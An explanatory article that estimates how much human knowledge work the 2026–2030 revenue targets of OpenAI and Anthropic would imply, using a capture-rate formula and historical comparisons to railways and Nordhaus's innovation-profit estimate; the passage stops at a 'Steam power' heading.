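# What the revenue targets of frontier AI labs imply about AI capability and economic impact

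## What revenue are the leading AI labs aiming for?

Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models and sell access to them. The two whose finances are best known publicly are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their revenues were small until recently. Anthropic, for example, took in $41 million in 2023, but it has told investors that it expects $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. OpenAI has told investors that it expects about $350 billion in 2030.

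Customers pay for AI largely because it does work that they would otherwise pay people to do, or work that nobody would have done. A revenue figure of that size therefore implies a forecast of how much work AI will do, how soon, and how much of the value its sellers will keep. Inferring this forecast from the figure takes care, partly because the press uses "revenue" to mean several different things.

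### What a frontier lab sells

Most of Anthropic's income comes from usage. Businesses connect their own software to Claude and pay for each token (a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one) that goes in or comes out. A model that spends an hour repairing a program uses far more tokens than one that answers a question, so the customer pays more. According to Financial Express's summary of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, the company expects such "consumption-based" sales to remain the large majority of its revenue. By 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue.

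OpenAI sells usage too, but it relies more on flat monthly subscriptions, paid by individuals or employers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users in early 2026. More than 900 million people used OpenAI's products each week, so the great majority paid nothing. OpenAI has begun to earn money from them through advertising, at a rate of about $3 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

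These income streams differ in how closely they track the amount of work the models do. Usage revenue rises when customers give the model more work. A subscriber pays the same in a busy month as in an idle one, and advertisers pay to reach an audience.

### Targets, forecasts, run rates and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company records as sales over a completed period, such as a quarter or a year. It is the only common revenue figure that measures actual sales for the whole period it covers.

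A run rate takes the revenue of a recent month or quarter and scales it up to a year. A company that earns $1 billion in October has a run rate of $12 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above its revenue for the past year. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, but its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion (Wang 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, Reuters). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, while The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives $13.1 billion for the year, citing internal documents that the news site The Information obtained.

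Companies choose their own way to calculate a run rate, and OpenAI's includes a small forecast. The company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent usage data, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

A revenue target is a company's own projection of its future annual revenue. Labs seldom publish their targets, which usually become public when someone who has seen an investor presentation talks to a reporter. An analyst forecast is a projection of the same company's revenue by a bank or research firm. The bank or firm builds its own model, may know less than the company does, and may also do business with the company.

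Any ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic by revenue is only approximate. The two labs have historically calculated revenue differently, according to Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A company that sells through another company's marketplace can count everything the customer pays or only the part it keeps. Cloud marketplaces run by other companies accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so this choice could change its total considerably.

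### Anthropic

Anthropic's past revenue is the best-documented figure here, because US law required the company to disclose it before its initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic booked $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It booked another $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, 47% more than in the second. Anthropic put its run rate at $81 billion on 31 October 2026, up $10 billion in a month.

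On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed, and raised about $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. A private sale of shares to Google, Nvidia and others was to bring in another $26 billion. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted shares, and about $1.1 trillion without them. At the start of December its market value was still around $1.5 trillion after sharp swings, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German wire report.

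Wang reported in August that bankers and investors were valuing Anthropic on its expected revenue in 2028, which is further ahead than they usually look. Two unnamed people familiar with the company's finances said it projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for that year. The leak is credible, as Wang had several other sources on the valuation, but Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, and later reports of the listing included no public confirmation of the figure.

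The 2030 revenue figures for Anthropic come from outside the company. Goldman Sachs analysts expect about $685 billion, according to a person familiar with the estimates who spoke to Bloomberg. The Financial Times had reported some of the numbers earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, points out that Goldman was one of the banks leading the share sale and so had an interest in making investors enthusiastic. Goldman and Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg. New Street Research, a brokerage, began covering Anthropic with a "buy" rating and publicly forecast that its revenue would grow from $53 billion in 2026 to $505 billion in 2030, as CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* reported on 17 November.

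New Street's starting point looks safe. Anthropic booked about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a last quarter at October's pace would add about $20 billion, bringing the year to about $53 billion. To reach the middle of its own range for 2028, Anthropic would have to grow by about 92% a year for two years. Reaching Goldman's figure for 2030 would then take growth of 87% a year, and reaching New Street's would take 61%. Goldman's analysts are therefore assuming that Anthropic can grow at close to its own planned rate for another two years, from a base nearly four times as large. The research firm New Constructs is more sceptical, and valued the whole company at as little as $144 billion.

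### OpenAI

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but has since put off listing until 2027, so there is no public prospectus to check its numbers against. Most of what follows comes from investor documents and anonymous sources, though Friar has confirmed some of it.

OpenAI's run rate caused the most confusion. *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports* (Dina, 2026) traces how the conflicting reports arose. In mid-August, Bloomberg and The Information put the run rate above $40 billion. That figure included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to cloud customers, although OpenAI had stopped receiving that income around April. On 29 September, Axios reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion for the end of September and attributed the higher number to investors who had tried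 to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's.

In The Information's slightly different account, one unnamed investor made an estimate after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The investor may have gone wrong by applying that growth to $40 billion, a figure that included the Microsoft income. That would give $68 billion, close to what Axios reported. Dividing $50 billion by 1.7 instead gives about $29 billion for the end of June, which is consistent with the revenue of a little under $7 billion that OpenAI booked in that quarter. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the $70 billion figure to investors at a separate event, but a source told CNN that the figure did not come from OpenAI.

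Later figures support the lower number. Friar said in an interview on 10 November that third-quarter revenue had reached $10 billion and annualized revenue about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道. The annualized figure is higher than four times quarterly revenue, or $40 billion, because of growth during the quarter and OpenAI's method of calculation.

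The $70 billion figure was also a forecast. Bloomberg reported on 9 October that OpenAI had told investors it expected a run rate of at least that much by the end of the year. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below what the company had hoped for. NDTV Profit infers from the size of the shortfall that OpenAI's year-end target was about $62 billion. But the shortfall may instead be measured against where OpenAI hoped to be in November on its way to $70 billion. A steady climb from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have passed $62 or $63 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that.

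OpenAI's revenue target for 2030 rose from more than $280 billion in February 2026 to $350 billion by September. CNBC first reported the earlier figure, and *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) says a person familiar with the matter also gave it to Bloomberg. The later figure has better support than most leaks because the Financial Times saw the company presentation that contained it. *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (CNA, 2026) gives projected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, or growth of about 77% a year, with a five-year total of $840 billion. OpenAI declined to comment, according to *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (The Straits Times), whose headline gives the cash burn in Singapore dollars.

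OpenAI's newest revenue figure is $105 billion for 2027. Several outlets reported it on 1 December, including dpa-AFX and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), but they count as one source because all rely on a single article in The Information. That article cited people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The $105 billion figure for 2027 is consistent with the other evidence. It is three times the $35 billion that OpenAI expects for 2026, and the 2026 figure is sound because the reported growth rates imply about $22 billion for the first three quarters, and a fourth quarter at November's pace would add $12.5 billion. The 2027 figure also fits the September presentation, since it would leave about $350 billion for 2028 and 2029 together. It is less clear whether OpenAI can reach it. Revenue would have to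 average slightly more than twice the November 2026 rate throughout 2027, and as recently as February OpenAI had planned on about $62 billion for that year.

### The figures side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. All amounts are in US dollars.

| Company | Kind of figure | Amount | Period or date | Who reported it | Confirmed by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
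| Anthropic | Booked revenue | 4.59 billion | 2025 | Anthropic's prospectus, via Financial Express | Yes |
| Anthropic | Booked revenue | 16.96 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's IPO filing | Yes |
| Anthropic | Run rate | 81 billion | 31 October 2026 | Anthropic's IPO filing | Yes |
| Anthropic | Company target | 190–200 billion | 2028 | Wang for Reuters, 14 August 2026, from two unnamed people | No; did not immediately respond |
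| Anthropic | Analyst forecast, Goldman Sachs | 685 billion | 2030 | Bloomberg, 10 November 2026, via Stanciuc | No; Goldman and Anthropic declined to comment |
| Anthropic | Analyst forecast, New Street | 505 billion | 2030 | New Street, 17 November 2026, via CNA | Not a company figure |
| OpenAI | Booked revenue | 13.1 billion | 2025 | The Information, from internal documents, via The Decoder | No public accounts |
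| OpenAI | Booked revenue | 10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Bloomberg, via The Straits Times; Friar, via 21世纪经济报道 | Yes, by Friar |
| OpenAI | Run rate | Nearly 70 billion | September 2026 | Axios, 29 September 2026, via Dina | No; later reports contradict it |
| OpenAI | Run rate | About 50 billion | End of September 2026 | Financial Times, 8 October 2026, via Dina | Yes, by Friar in November |
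| OpenAI | Run rate | 50 billion | End of November 2026 | Wall Street Journal, via Landymore | No |
| OpenAI | Company target | 105 billion | 2027 | The Information, 1 December 2026, via CNA | No; did not immediately respond |
| OpenAI | Company target, since raised | Over 280 billion | 2030 | Ghaffary for Bloomberg, 20 February 2026, from one unnamed person | No |
| OpenAI | Company target | 350 billion | 2030 | Financial Times, 18 September 2026, from a company presentation, via CNA | No; declined to comment |

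These amounts are revenue, not profit. OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing by the end of 2030, slightly more than all the revenue it expects over the same years. Goldman's analysts expect Anthropic's computing bill to approach $400 billion a year by 2030, and do not expect the company to generate spare cash before then.

### From revenue to capability

A lab can set such revenue targets without predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. Definitions of AGI differ over whether physical work counts, how much "most" is, and whether the AI has to match an average worker or an expert, so a forecast date means little unless the forecaster specifies a definition. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, and means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. A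 system that met a definition of AGI could change little for years if few firms used it, and AI that fell short of AGI might still transform the economy.

Neither definition involves revenue, so something has to connect them. At its simplest, revenue is the amount of work done multiplied by the price of that work. For a single lab the expression needs two more terms:

**R = C × a × s × p**

Here R is the lab's annual revenue, C is the amount of work that AI is able to do, a is the fraction of it that customers actually hand over to AI, s is the lab's share of that business, and p is the average price per unit of work. Capability appears directly only in C. (It also affects the other terms, since a better model can win customers and command a higher price.)

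OpenAI's $350 billion revenue target for 2030 is compatible with fairly limited AI that sells at a high price and with very capable AI that competition has made cheap. For example, at an invented price of $10 for work that would take a skilled person an hour, OpenAI's models would have to do 35 billion hours of work in 2030. At $1 an hour, also an invented price, they would have to do 350 billion. If OpenAI had half the market and customers handed over only a fifth of what AI could do for them, the total work AI could do would have to be ten times larger in either case.

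The formula fits usage-priced sales best, consumer subscriptions only loosely, and advertising badly, because what advertisers pay depends on how many people see their ads. A dollar of OpenAI's revenue is therefore weaker evidence about automated work than a dollar of Anthropic's.

Missed revenue targets are as hard to interpret as the targets themselves, because revenue alone doesn't show why growth stalled. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and its revenue rose quickly for a quarter, so usage must have grown faster than prices fell. Its run rate was then flat for two months. Insiders blamed the weak debut of a new model, GPT-6.2, and customers not increasing their spending. The stall could reflect a shortfall in capability, slower adoption, sales lost to Anthropic, or customers getting more done for the same money.

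If p, a and s have upper limits, a revenue target implies a minimum level of capability, because C must be at least R divided by the product of those limits. Adoption and market share cannot exceed 100%. Price has no such natural limit, but a customer will rarely pay more for an AI's work than a competent person would charge for the same work.

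## How much human work would that revenue represent?

Because human pay roughly caps the price of AI's work, a lab's revenue implies a minimum amount of human work. If AI vendors earn $1 billion from work that people would have done, those people would have earned at least $1 billion for it. They would probably have earned much more, because few firms would bother switching to AI that cost as much as a person. How much more depends on the price of AI relative to human pay.

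### The conversion

Let R be the annual revenue of one or more labs. Only a fraction, a, of this revenue is for work that people would otherwise be paid to do, such as drafting a contract. The relevant revenue is therefore a × R, which excludes payments from advertisers.

The capture rate, c, reflects the price of AI relative to people. It is AI vendors' revenue from a body of work divided by what people would have earned for doing that work. If a firm pays $100 in usage fees for a model to translate a manual, instead of paying a translator $1,000, the capture rate is 0.1. The firm saves $900, some of which it may pass on to its customers through lower prices.

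Dividing aR by c therefore gives the pay that people would have earned for the same work. In the translator's case, $100 divided by 0.1 gives back the $1,000. The last term is the wage bill, W, the total that people earn in a year for some body of work, such as all the office work in the world. Dividing by W gives the implied automation share:

**s = aR / (cW)**

This is the fraction of the wage bill that AI must replace or match to bring in the revenue. (In the earlier formula, R = C × a × s × p, a stood for adoption and s for market share. The price p reappears here inside the capture rate, which is p divided by what a person would charge for the same unit of work.)

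The formula can also be written as c × s = aR/W. For a given revenue target and wage bill, the right-hand side is constant, so halving the capture rate doubles the implied automation share.

### Why the capture rate is the least certain term

Revenue targets change quickly. In late 2025 Anthropic was planning on at most $70 billion for 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Wang reported that by August 2026 it was projecting nearly three times as much. R is an input to the conversion, which shows how much work a target would take whether or not the lab reaches it.

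The fraction a cannot exceed 1, and the mix of customers gives some idea of its size. Goldman's analysts expect $586 billion of Anthropic's $685 billion in 2030 revenue to come from business customers, according to Stanciuc, and businesses mostly buy AI to get work done. Statistics on pay narrow down W once it is clear which workers to count.

The capture rate has no such reference point. To calculate it, a firm would have to know what it would have paid people to do the same work, and firms seldom track that. The rate could be close to 1 for some tasks and a few hundredths for others.

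Competition pushes the capture rate down. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cutting the price of running AI by 30% to 50% a year. If human pay stayed the same and the price of every task fell at that rate, a capture rate of 0.3 in 2026 would drop by 2030 to about 0.07 with 30% annual cuts, or to less than 0.02 with 50% cuts. Labs can counter this by selling newer models that do harder work at higher prices. Longer tasks also use more tokens. The price of having AI do an hour's worth of human work can therefore fall more slowly than the price of a token, or even rise.

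A vendor's costs limit how far its prices can fall, but Anthropic has room to cut. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones*, puts the company's gross margin at 85% in the first half of 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so Anthropic could have charged far less without losing money on each sale. But it could not have kept developing new models at those prices. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $9 billion in those six months, which is more than half of its revenue.

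The capture rate also varies from country to country, even when AI's price is the same. If a model charges $5 for a task that takes a person an hour, the capture rate is 0.1 where people earn $50 an hour and 1 where they earn $5. Customers in high-wage countries save the most by switching, which is a reason to expect low capture rates where AI sells best.

Suppose half of a lab's revenue comes from work with a capture rate of 0.5 and half from work with a rate of 0.1. The overall rate is about 0.17, well below the midpoint of 0.3, because each dollar earned at the lower rate represents five times as much human work. A modest amount of revenue from very cheap AI can therefore raise the implied automation share a lot.

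In a few cases c might exceed 1. A company with a security hole in its website may pay more for an AI to fix it in ten minutes than for a programmer to fix it in two days. But this requires customers to value speed or quality highly and to have no cheaper AI available.

### A worked example for 2030

Adding OpenAI's own 2030 revenue target of $350 billion to Goldman's forecast for Anthropic gives $1,035 billion. Like Goldman, OpenAI had a reason to aim high. Its target appeared in a private presentation in July 2026 related to a computing deal, according to a source cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Sees Burning Through $278 Billion by 2030*, and a supplier in such a deal wants to know that OpenAI can pay.

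If $100 billion of OpenAI's total is advertising, and the remaining $935 billion all pays for work that people would otherwise have done, then *a* is about 0.9. For *W*, we use Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion for the value of the world's knowledge work, such as law, accounting, programming and research.

At a capture rate of 1, the implied automation share is 935 divided by 40,000, or 2.3%. At 0.3 it is 7.8%, and at 0.1 it is 23%. The last two rates are illustrations. Evidence about the share of the value that sellers of earlier technologies kept can only partly settle which of them is closer to the true rate.

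The 2.3% is a minimum unless customers pay more than human rates. It also implies that if the capture rate c were below about 0.023, AI would have to do more than all the world's knowledge work to bring in $935 billion. If prices halved every year, starting from a capture rate of 0.3, the rate would fall below that level before the end of 2030. The labs could then meet the combined figure only by selling a great deal of work that nobody does today.

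The same calculation for late 2026 gives a baseline. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's of $50 billion, less about $3 billion of advertising, come to $128 billion. That revenue would represent work worth 0.3% of $40 trillion at a capture rate of 1, or 1.1% at a rate of 0.3. The 2030 figure is about seven times as large. This multiple is more reliable than the percentages because it is the same at any capture rate, as long as the rate doesn't change between 2026 and 2030. If the capture rate fell to a third of its present level by 2030, the labs' models would have to do about 22 times as much work as they do now, measured by what people would earn for it.

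### Where the $40 trillion comes from

Companies about to sell shares often give investors a total addressable market, the yearly revenue they would have if they captured all the demand they could serve. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't explicitly give one. According to *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, the company wrote that it believed the work of knowledge workers represented "more than $40 trillion in economic value" in 2025. The article treats that figure as the implied market and says that a market defined so broadly is hard for outsiders to verify.

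The prospectus describes the opportunity as raising output. With AI making knowledge workers more productive, it states, "our near-term opportunity is to expand this value and accelerate economic growth." "Near-term" may be an important qualification. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. A company that succeeded at that could soon sell much more than help for existing workers.

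Anthropic also cited an estimate from the research firm IDC that AI investment would have a cumulative global economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and added that the true impact could be greater. The $22.5 trillion estimate covers several years and measures economic impact, so it can't be used as W.

Other companies have measured their markets in different ways. The cloud data company Snowflake multiplied its number of potential customers by what each might spend, according to Hindustan Times. Airbnb's 2020 estimate of $3.4 trillion covered spending on short stays, long stays and "experiences" from any supplier. Uber reached $6 trillion in 2019 by valuing all the miles that people travel by private car and public transport worldwide, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. SpaceX claimed $28.5 trillion in 2026, mostly from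 projections for AI, with much less from rockets and satellite internet.

Snowflake's total can be compared with a sales forecast because its method starts from what customers might pay for its kind of product. Anthropic's $40 trillion is the value of work that people now do, whatever customers might pay for an AI version. Even if AI did all of that work, vendors would earn $40 trillion only at a capture rate of 1, and $4 trillion at a rate of 0.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* argues that Uber, SpaceX and Anthropic each stretched the definition of a market until the number no longer constrained anything. That is a fair objection to using $40 trillion as a sales ceiling, but it matters less for the conversion, which uses the number only to measure existing work and accounts for vendors' share separately through the capture rate.

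The $40 trillion claim covers the whole world, which produced $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank data in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The claim is therefore about a third of world output, which is high but not impossible. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called it absurd in August, when the Journal had reported that the figure would be above $30 trillion. He compared it with the annual output of the United States alone, which is $32.5 trillion.

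Alex Brunicki of the venture capital firm Backed VC was more sympathetic. He told Nolan that when a model does a whole job, as Claude arguably does with some programming, its market is essentially the labour market for that work. He doubted that Anthropic could keep a large share of that market, because companies may turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems. He expected professional investors to treat the number as a mission statement and base their own revenue forecasts on contracts and products, but thought small investors might take it at face value.

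Xataka interprets the $40 trillion as roughly the combined pay of the world's lawyers, analysts, programmers, translators and other professionals. The article contrasts this with older software such as Excel, which made accountants more productive but left them with their jobs and salaries. Microsoft's market was only a fraction of what its users produced, whereas the article argues that Anthropic's market is the worker's entire pay.

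Two of these articles come close to the conversion but don't use a capture rate. Hindustan Times notes that even extraordinary growth could leave Anthropic with a small share of the $40 trillion. That comparison is equivalent to setting c to 1, which gives the lowest possible estimate of automation. Xataka asks how much of the money will keep reaching workers and how much will go to Anthropic's shareholders, but leaves out the employers who buy the AI. Workers could lose far more than the labs gain, because at a capture rate of 0.3, an employer that replaces $1 of wages pays the vendor 30 cents and keeps 70, at least until competition forces it to cut its own prices.

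### A different wage bill

Anthropic's figure is for "economic value", but the formula uses workers' pay. The two may differ greatly, because an employer usually hopes to earn more from a worker than the worker costs.

World output provides a rough check on the $40 trillion. Suppose that half of the $118 trillion went to pay, which is close to most economists' estimates. The wage bill for all work, including manual work, was then about $59 trillion. If the $40 trillion were entirely pay, knowledge workers would have received about two-thirds of that wage bill. This looks too high, even though they earn more than average, because most of the world's workers are farmers, builders, drivers, cleaners and factory and shop workers. Anthropic is probably counting something beyond pay or using a broad definition of knowledge work. If knowledge workers received half of all pay instead, their wage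 bill would be about $30 trillion, and every implied share would be about a third higher.

Half of Hickey's $32.5 trillion gives a US wage bill of about $16 trillion. The shares in the table's US row are upper limits because they divide the labs' worldwide revenue by this wage bill, as if every customer were American. If half of the revenue came from the United States, those shares would halve.

The table shows how the implied automation share changes with each choice. The lower forecast for Anthropic is New Street's $505 billion, which CNA reported. For Anthropic's 2028 target, the table uses the midpoint of the company's range and assumes that all the revenue pays for work that people would otherwise do.

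| Revenue counted | Wage bill | c = 1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs' run rates, late 2026: $128 billion | Knowledge work, Anthropic's figure: $40 trillion | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Anthropic's 2028 target: $195 billion | Knowledge work, Anthropic's figure: $40 trillion | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Both labs in 2030, Goldman's forecast for Anthropic: $935 billion | Knowledge work, Anthropic's figure: $40 trillion | 2.3% | 7.8% | 23% |
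| Both labs in 2030, New Street's forecast for Anthropic: $755 billion | Knowledge work, Anthropic's figure: $40 trillion | 1.9% | 6.3% | 19% |
| Both labs in 2030, Goldman's forecast for Anthropic: $935 billion | Half of world pay: $29.5 trillion | 3.2% | 11% | 32% |
| Both labs in 2030, Goldman's forecast for Anthropic: $935 billion | All world pay: $59 trillion | 1.6% | 5.3% | 16% |
| Both labs in 2030, Goldman's forecast for Anthropic: $935 billion | All US pay: $16 trillion | 5.8% | 19% | 58% |

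Using New Street's forecast instead of Goldman's lowers the result by about a fifth. Setting the wage bill at all of world pay, rather than half, cuts the result in half. Lowering the capture rate from 0.3 to 0.1 triples the result.

Anthropic's 2028 target looks modest on its own. It would require the company's models to do less than 5% of the world's knowledge work even at a capture rate of 0.1, and less than 2% at 0.3. Work done by other companies' models would add to that total.

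### Where the conversion can mislead

Much of today's AI use helps people with their work, and the formula treats this the same way as replacement. Suppose a programmer earns $100,000 a year and hands one day's work in five to a model. The model then does work that accounts for $20,000 of her pay. If her employer spends $6,000 a year on it, the capture rate is 0.3. She still has her job, and her employer may use the freed day to produce more software or, over time, hire fewer programmers. The implied automation share is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether employment falls.

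Checking the model's output takes time too. If the programmer spends half of her free day checking it, the model saves only $10,000 worth of work and the capture rate rises to 0.6. Revenue then represents half as much human work as we would estimate from the model's output alone.

AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A small shop might pay $50 for a custom stock-keeping program that a programmer would have charged $5,000 to write. The shop would never have spent $5,000, so no programmer lost that income, and valuing the program at $5,000 would greatly overstate how much labour AI replaces. Revenue from such work should be excluded from *a*, and it could be a large part of the total. *How much more software do we really need?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, concludes that we probably need a lot more, though not necessarily the kinds that have made money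 so far. If half of the $935 billion paid for such work, the implied shares would be 1.2%, 3.9% and 12%.

Similarly, someone who subscribes to ChatGPT for recipes and travel plans probably never paid a cook or a travel agent for advice. The worked example counts all subscriptions as payment for work, along with the roughly $100 billion that Goldman expects Anthropic to earn from non-business customers, so its value for *a* is probably too high.

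Some business spending on AI will replace spending on software. If a firm cancels a $50,000 licence for a customer-service program and pays $30,000 for a model that does the same job, its wage bill doesn't change. The software company may later need fewer staff, but the licence fee also covered its profits and marketing, so the $30,000 of AI revenue is a poor guide to how many jobs it will cut. Such spending also lowers a.

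AI may be doing much more human work than the labs' revenue indicates, because some of its use doesn't earn them money. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and some of them use it for their jobs. Companies can also run open-weight models on their own computers without paying a frontier lab. A low implied share therefore doesn't rule out widespread automation.

The wage bill will also have changed by 2030. If the $40 trillion for 2025 grew by 5% a year through inflation and ordinary growth, it would reach about $51 trillion, and the implied shares would fall to 1.8%, 6.1% and 18%. AI might also push pay down, which makes the calculation circular. If translators' rates halved because models translate so cheaply, the models' capture rate would double when measured against the new rates, even though their price and output had not changed. To avoid this, both W and c should use the pay that people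 would have received without AI, which statisticians can only estimate.

How many jobs AI would replace depends on how its share of the wage bill is spread across workers. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a model may be good at some and useless at others. If AI did 7.8% of every knowledge worker's work, it would take over about three hours of a 40-hour week, and most people would keep their jobs. If the 7.8% instead consisted of whole jobs at average pay, about one knowledge worker in 13 would be out of work or doing something else.

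The share counts work by what it pays, not by how long it takes, so one hour from a lawyer who earns $100 an hour counts as much as ten hours from a clerk who earns $10 an hour. Labs that focused on highly paid professionals in rich countries could meet the same revenue target while taking over far fewer hours of human work than labs that sold mainly to call centres.

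## How much of the value did sellers of earlier technologies keep?

Nobody has measured the capture rate for AI across the economy. But economic historians have estimated how much users saved when earlier technologies replaced more expensive ways of doing things. Those estimates can narrow the range of plausible capture rates if they measure the same thing, but the best-known one measures something different.

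### Nordhaus's 2.2%

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value their innovations create for society. Joseph Schumpeter had argued that a firm with a better product or process earns unusually high profits until its rivals catch up.

In Nordhaus's model, an innovator who makes something cheaper to produce passes most of the saving on through lower prices and keeps the rest as extra profit. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the saving at first, and judged that this profit shrinks by about 20% a year as others imitate them. If an innovation saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, while the $100 saving continues. In a simplified version of the model, where the saving lasts forever and money loses 9% of its value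 for each year of delay, the innovator's share of the total saving is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%.

Nordhaus counted only profits above the ordinary return on capital, in US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. The capture rate includes all of a vendor's revenue, most of which may go on wages, electricity, computers and ordinary returns to investors. Nordhaus also divided by the saving left after the cost of production, while the denominator of the capture rate is everything people would have earned for the work.

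Suppose a firm would pay people $1,000 for a job and an AI vendor does it for $300. If the vendor's costs, including an ordinary return for its investors, are $284, its extra profit is $16. Society saves $716, so the vendor keeps 2.2% of the saving, but the capture rate is 0.3. More generally, if k is the vendor's cost as a fraction of human pay and n is its share of the saving, then:

**c = k + n(1 − k)**

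With n at 0.022, the capture rate is 0.04 if the vendor's cost is 2% of human pay, and 0.80 if it is 80%. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore compatible with almost any capture rate. Mistakenly using 2.2% as the capture rate in the conversion would suggest that the labs need to do about 106% of the world's knowledge work to earn the $935 billion in the 2030 example. A lab that spends more than it earns, as OpenAI expects to do through 2030, has a negative extra profit but a positive capture rate.

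### Railways

Historians of railways have a measure that comes closer to what the conversion needs. The social saving of a technology is the extra amount that society would have to pay to do the same things without it, as Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains. If R is the sellers' revenue and S is the social saving, the old method would have cost R + S. The historical counterpart of the capture rate is therefore:

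**c = R / (R + S)**

This is the new price divided by the old one. *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth* (Crafts, 2010) gives an equivalent formula, in which the saving divided by revenue equals the old price divided by the new price, minus 1.

Robert Fogel introduced the method in the 1960s to test the common belief that railways had been indispensable to American growth. He estimated the cost of moving the freight of 1890 by water and wagon instead, and designed 5,000 miles of canals that might have been worth building without railways. The saving on freight was at most 4.7% of national output. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income.

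Fogel's critics disagreed about whether his estimate was too high or too low. Albert Fishlow's estimate was about twice as large. Peter McClelland objected that prices may differ from costs, and that carrying much more traffic might have made canals more expensive or cheaper. Paul David argued that cheap transport let other industries grow and cut their own costs, which could make the true benefit ten times as large, but Leunig notes that David gave no examples. Boyd and Walton pointed out that the method assumes people would have bought just as much transport at the old price. When they allowed for fewer journeys at higher prices, the estimated saving on passenger travel fell by 45%. Fogel later agreed that historians should estimate how demand responds to price.

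British railways' receipts were 6.0% of GDP in 1870–1910, and their profits were 2.7% (Crafts 2003, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*). Much of that profit was an ordinary return on a large investment. In 1850–70, profits were 2.1% of GDP and the railways' capital was worth about 30% of GDP, which implies a return of roughly 7% a year.

Passengers gained much more than the railways' owners. Leunig's earlier study, *Time is Money* (2006), puts the social saving from passenger travel in England and Wales at 14% of national income in 1912, mostly because trains were faster. Receipts of 6% imply a capture rate of at most about 0.3, since the receipts include freight and the saving doesn't. Some of the time saved was leisure, which nobody would have been paid for.

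James Foreman-Peck estimated that going by stagecoach cost at least eight, and perhaps twelve, times as much as going by train in 1865, which implies a capture rate of 0.08 to 0.13. Freight gives a higher figure because canals were already a good alternative. Gary Hawke estimated that railways saved 4.1% of national income on British freight in 1865. The railways' total receipts were about 4% of GDP, so the capture rate for freight was at most about 0.5.

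The passenger figures also show why a low capture rate can mislead. Foreman-Peck estimated that each 1% fall in price raised travel by about 1.3%. At that rate, cutting the price to an eighth would multiply journeys by about 15, most of which would never have been made by coach. Valuing them all at the coach fare would make the railways appear to have replaced a coaching industry 15 times its actual size. In the conversion, the capture rate c was about 0.13, but a was only about 0.07, because about a fifteenth of the revenue came from journeys that people would otherwise have made by coach.

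### Steam power

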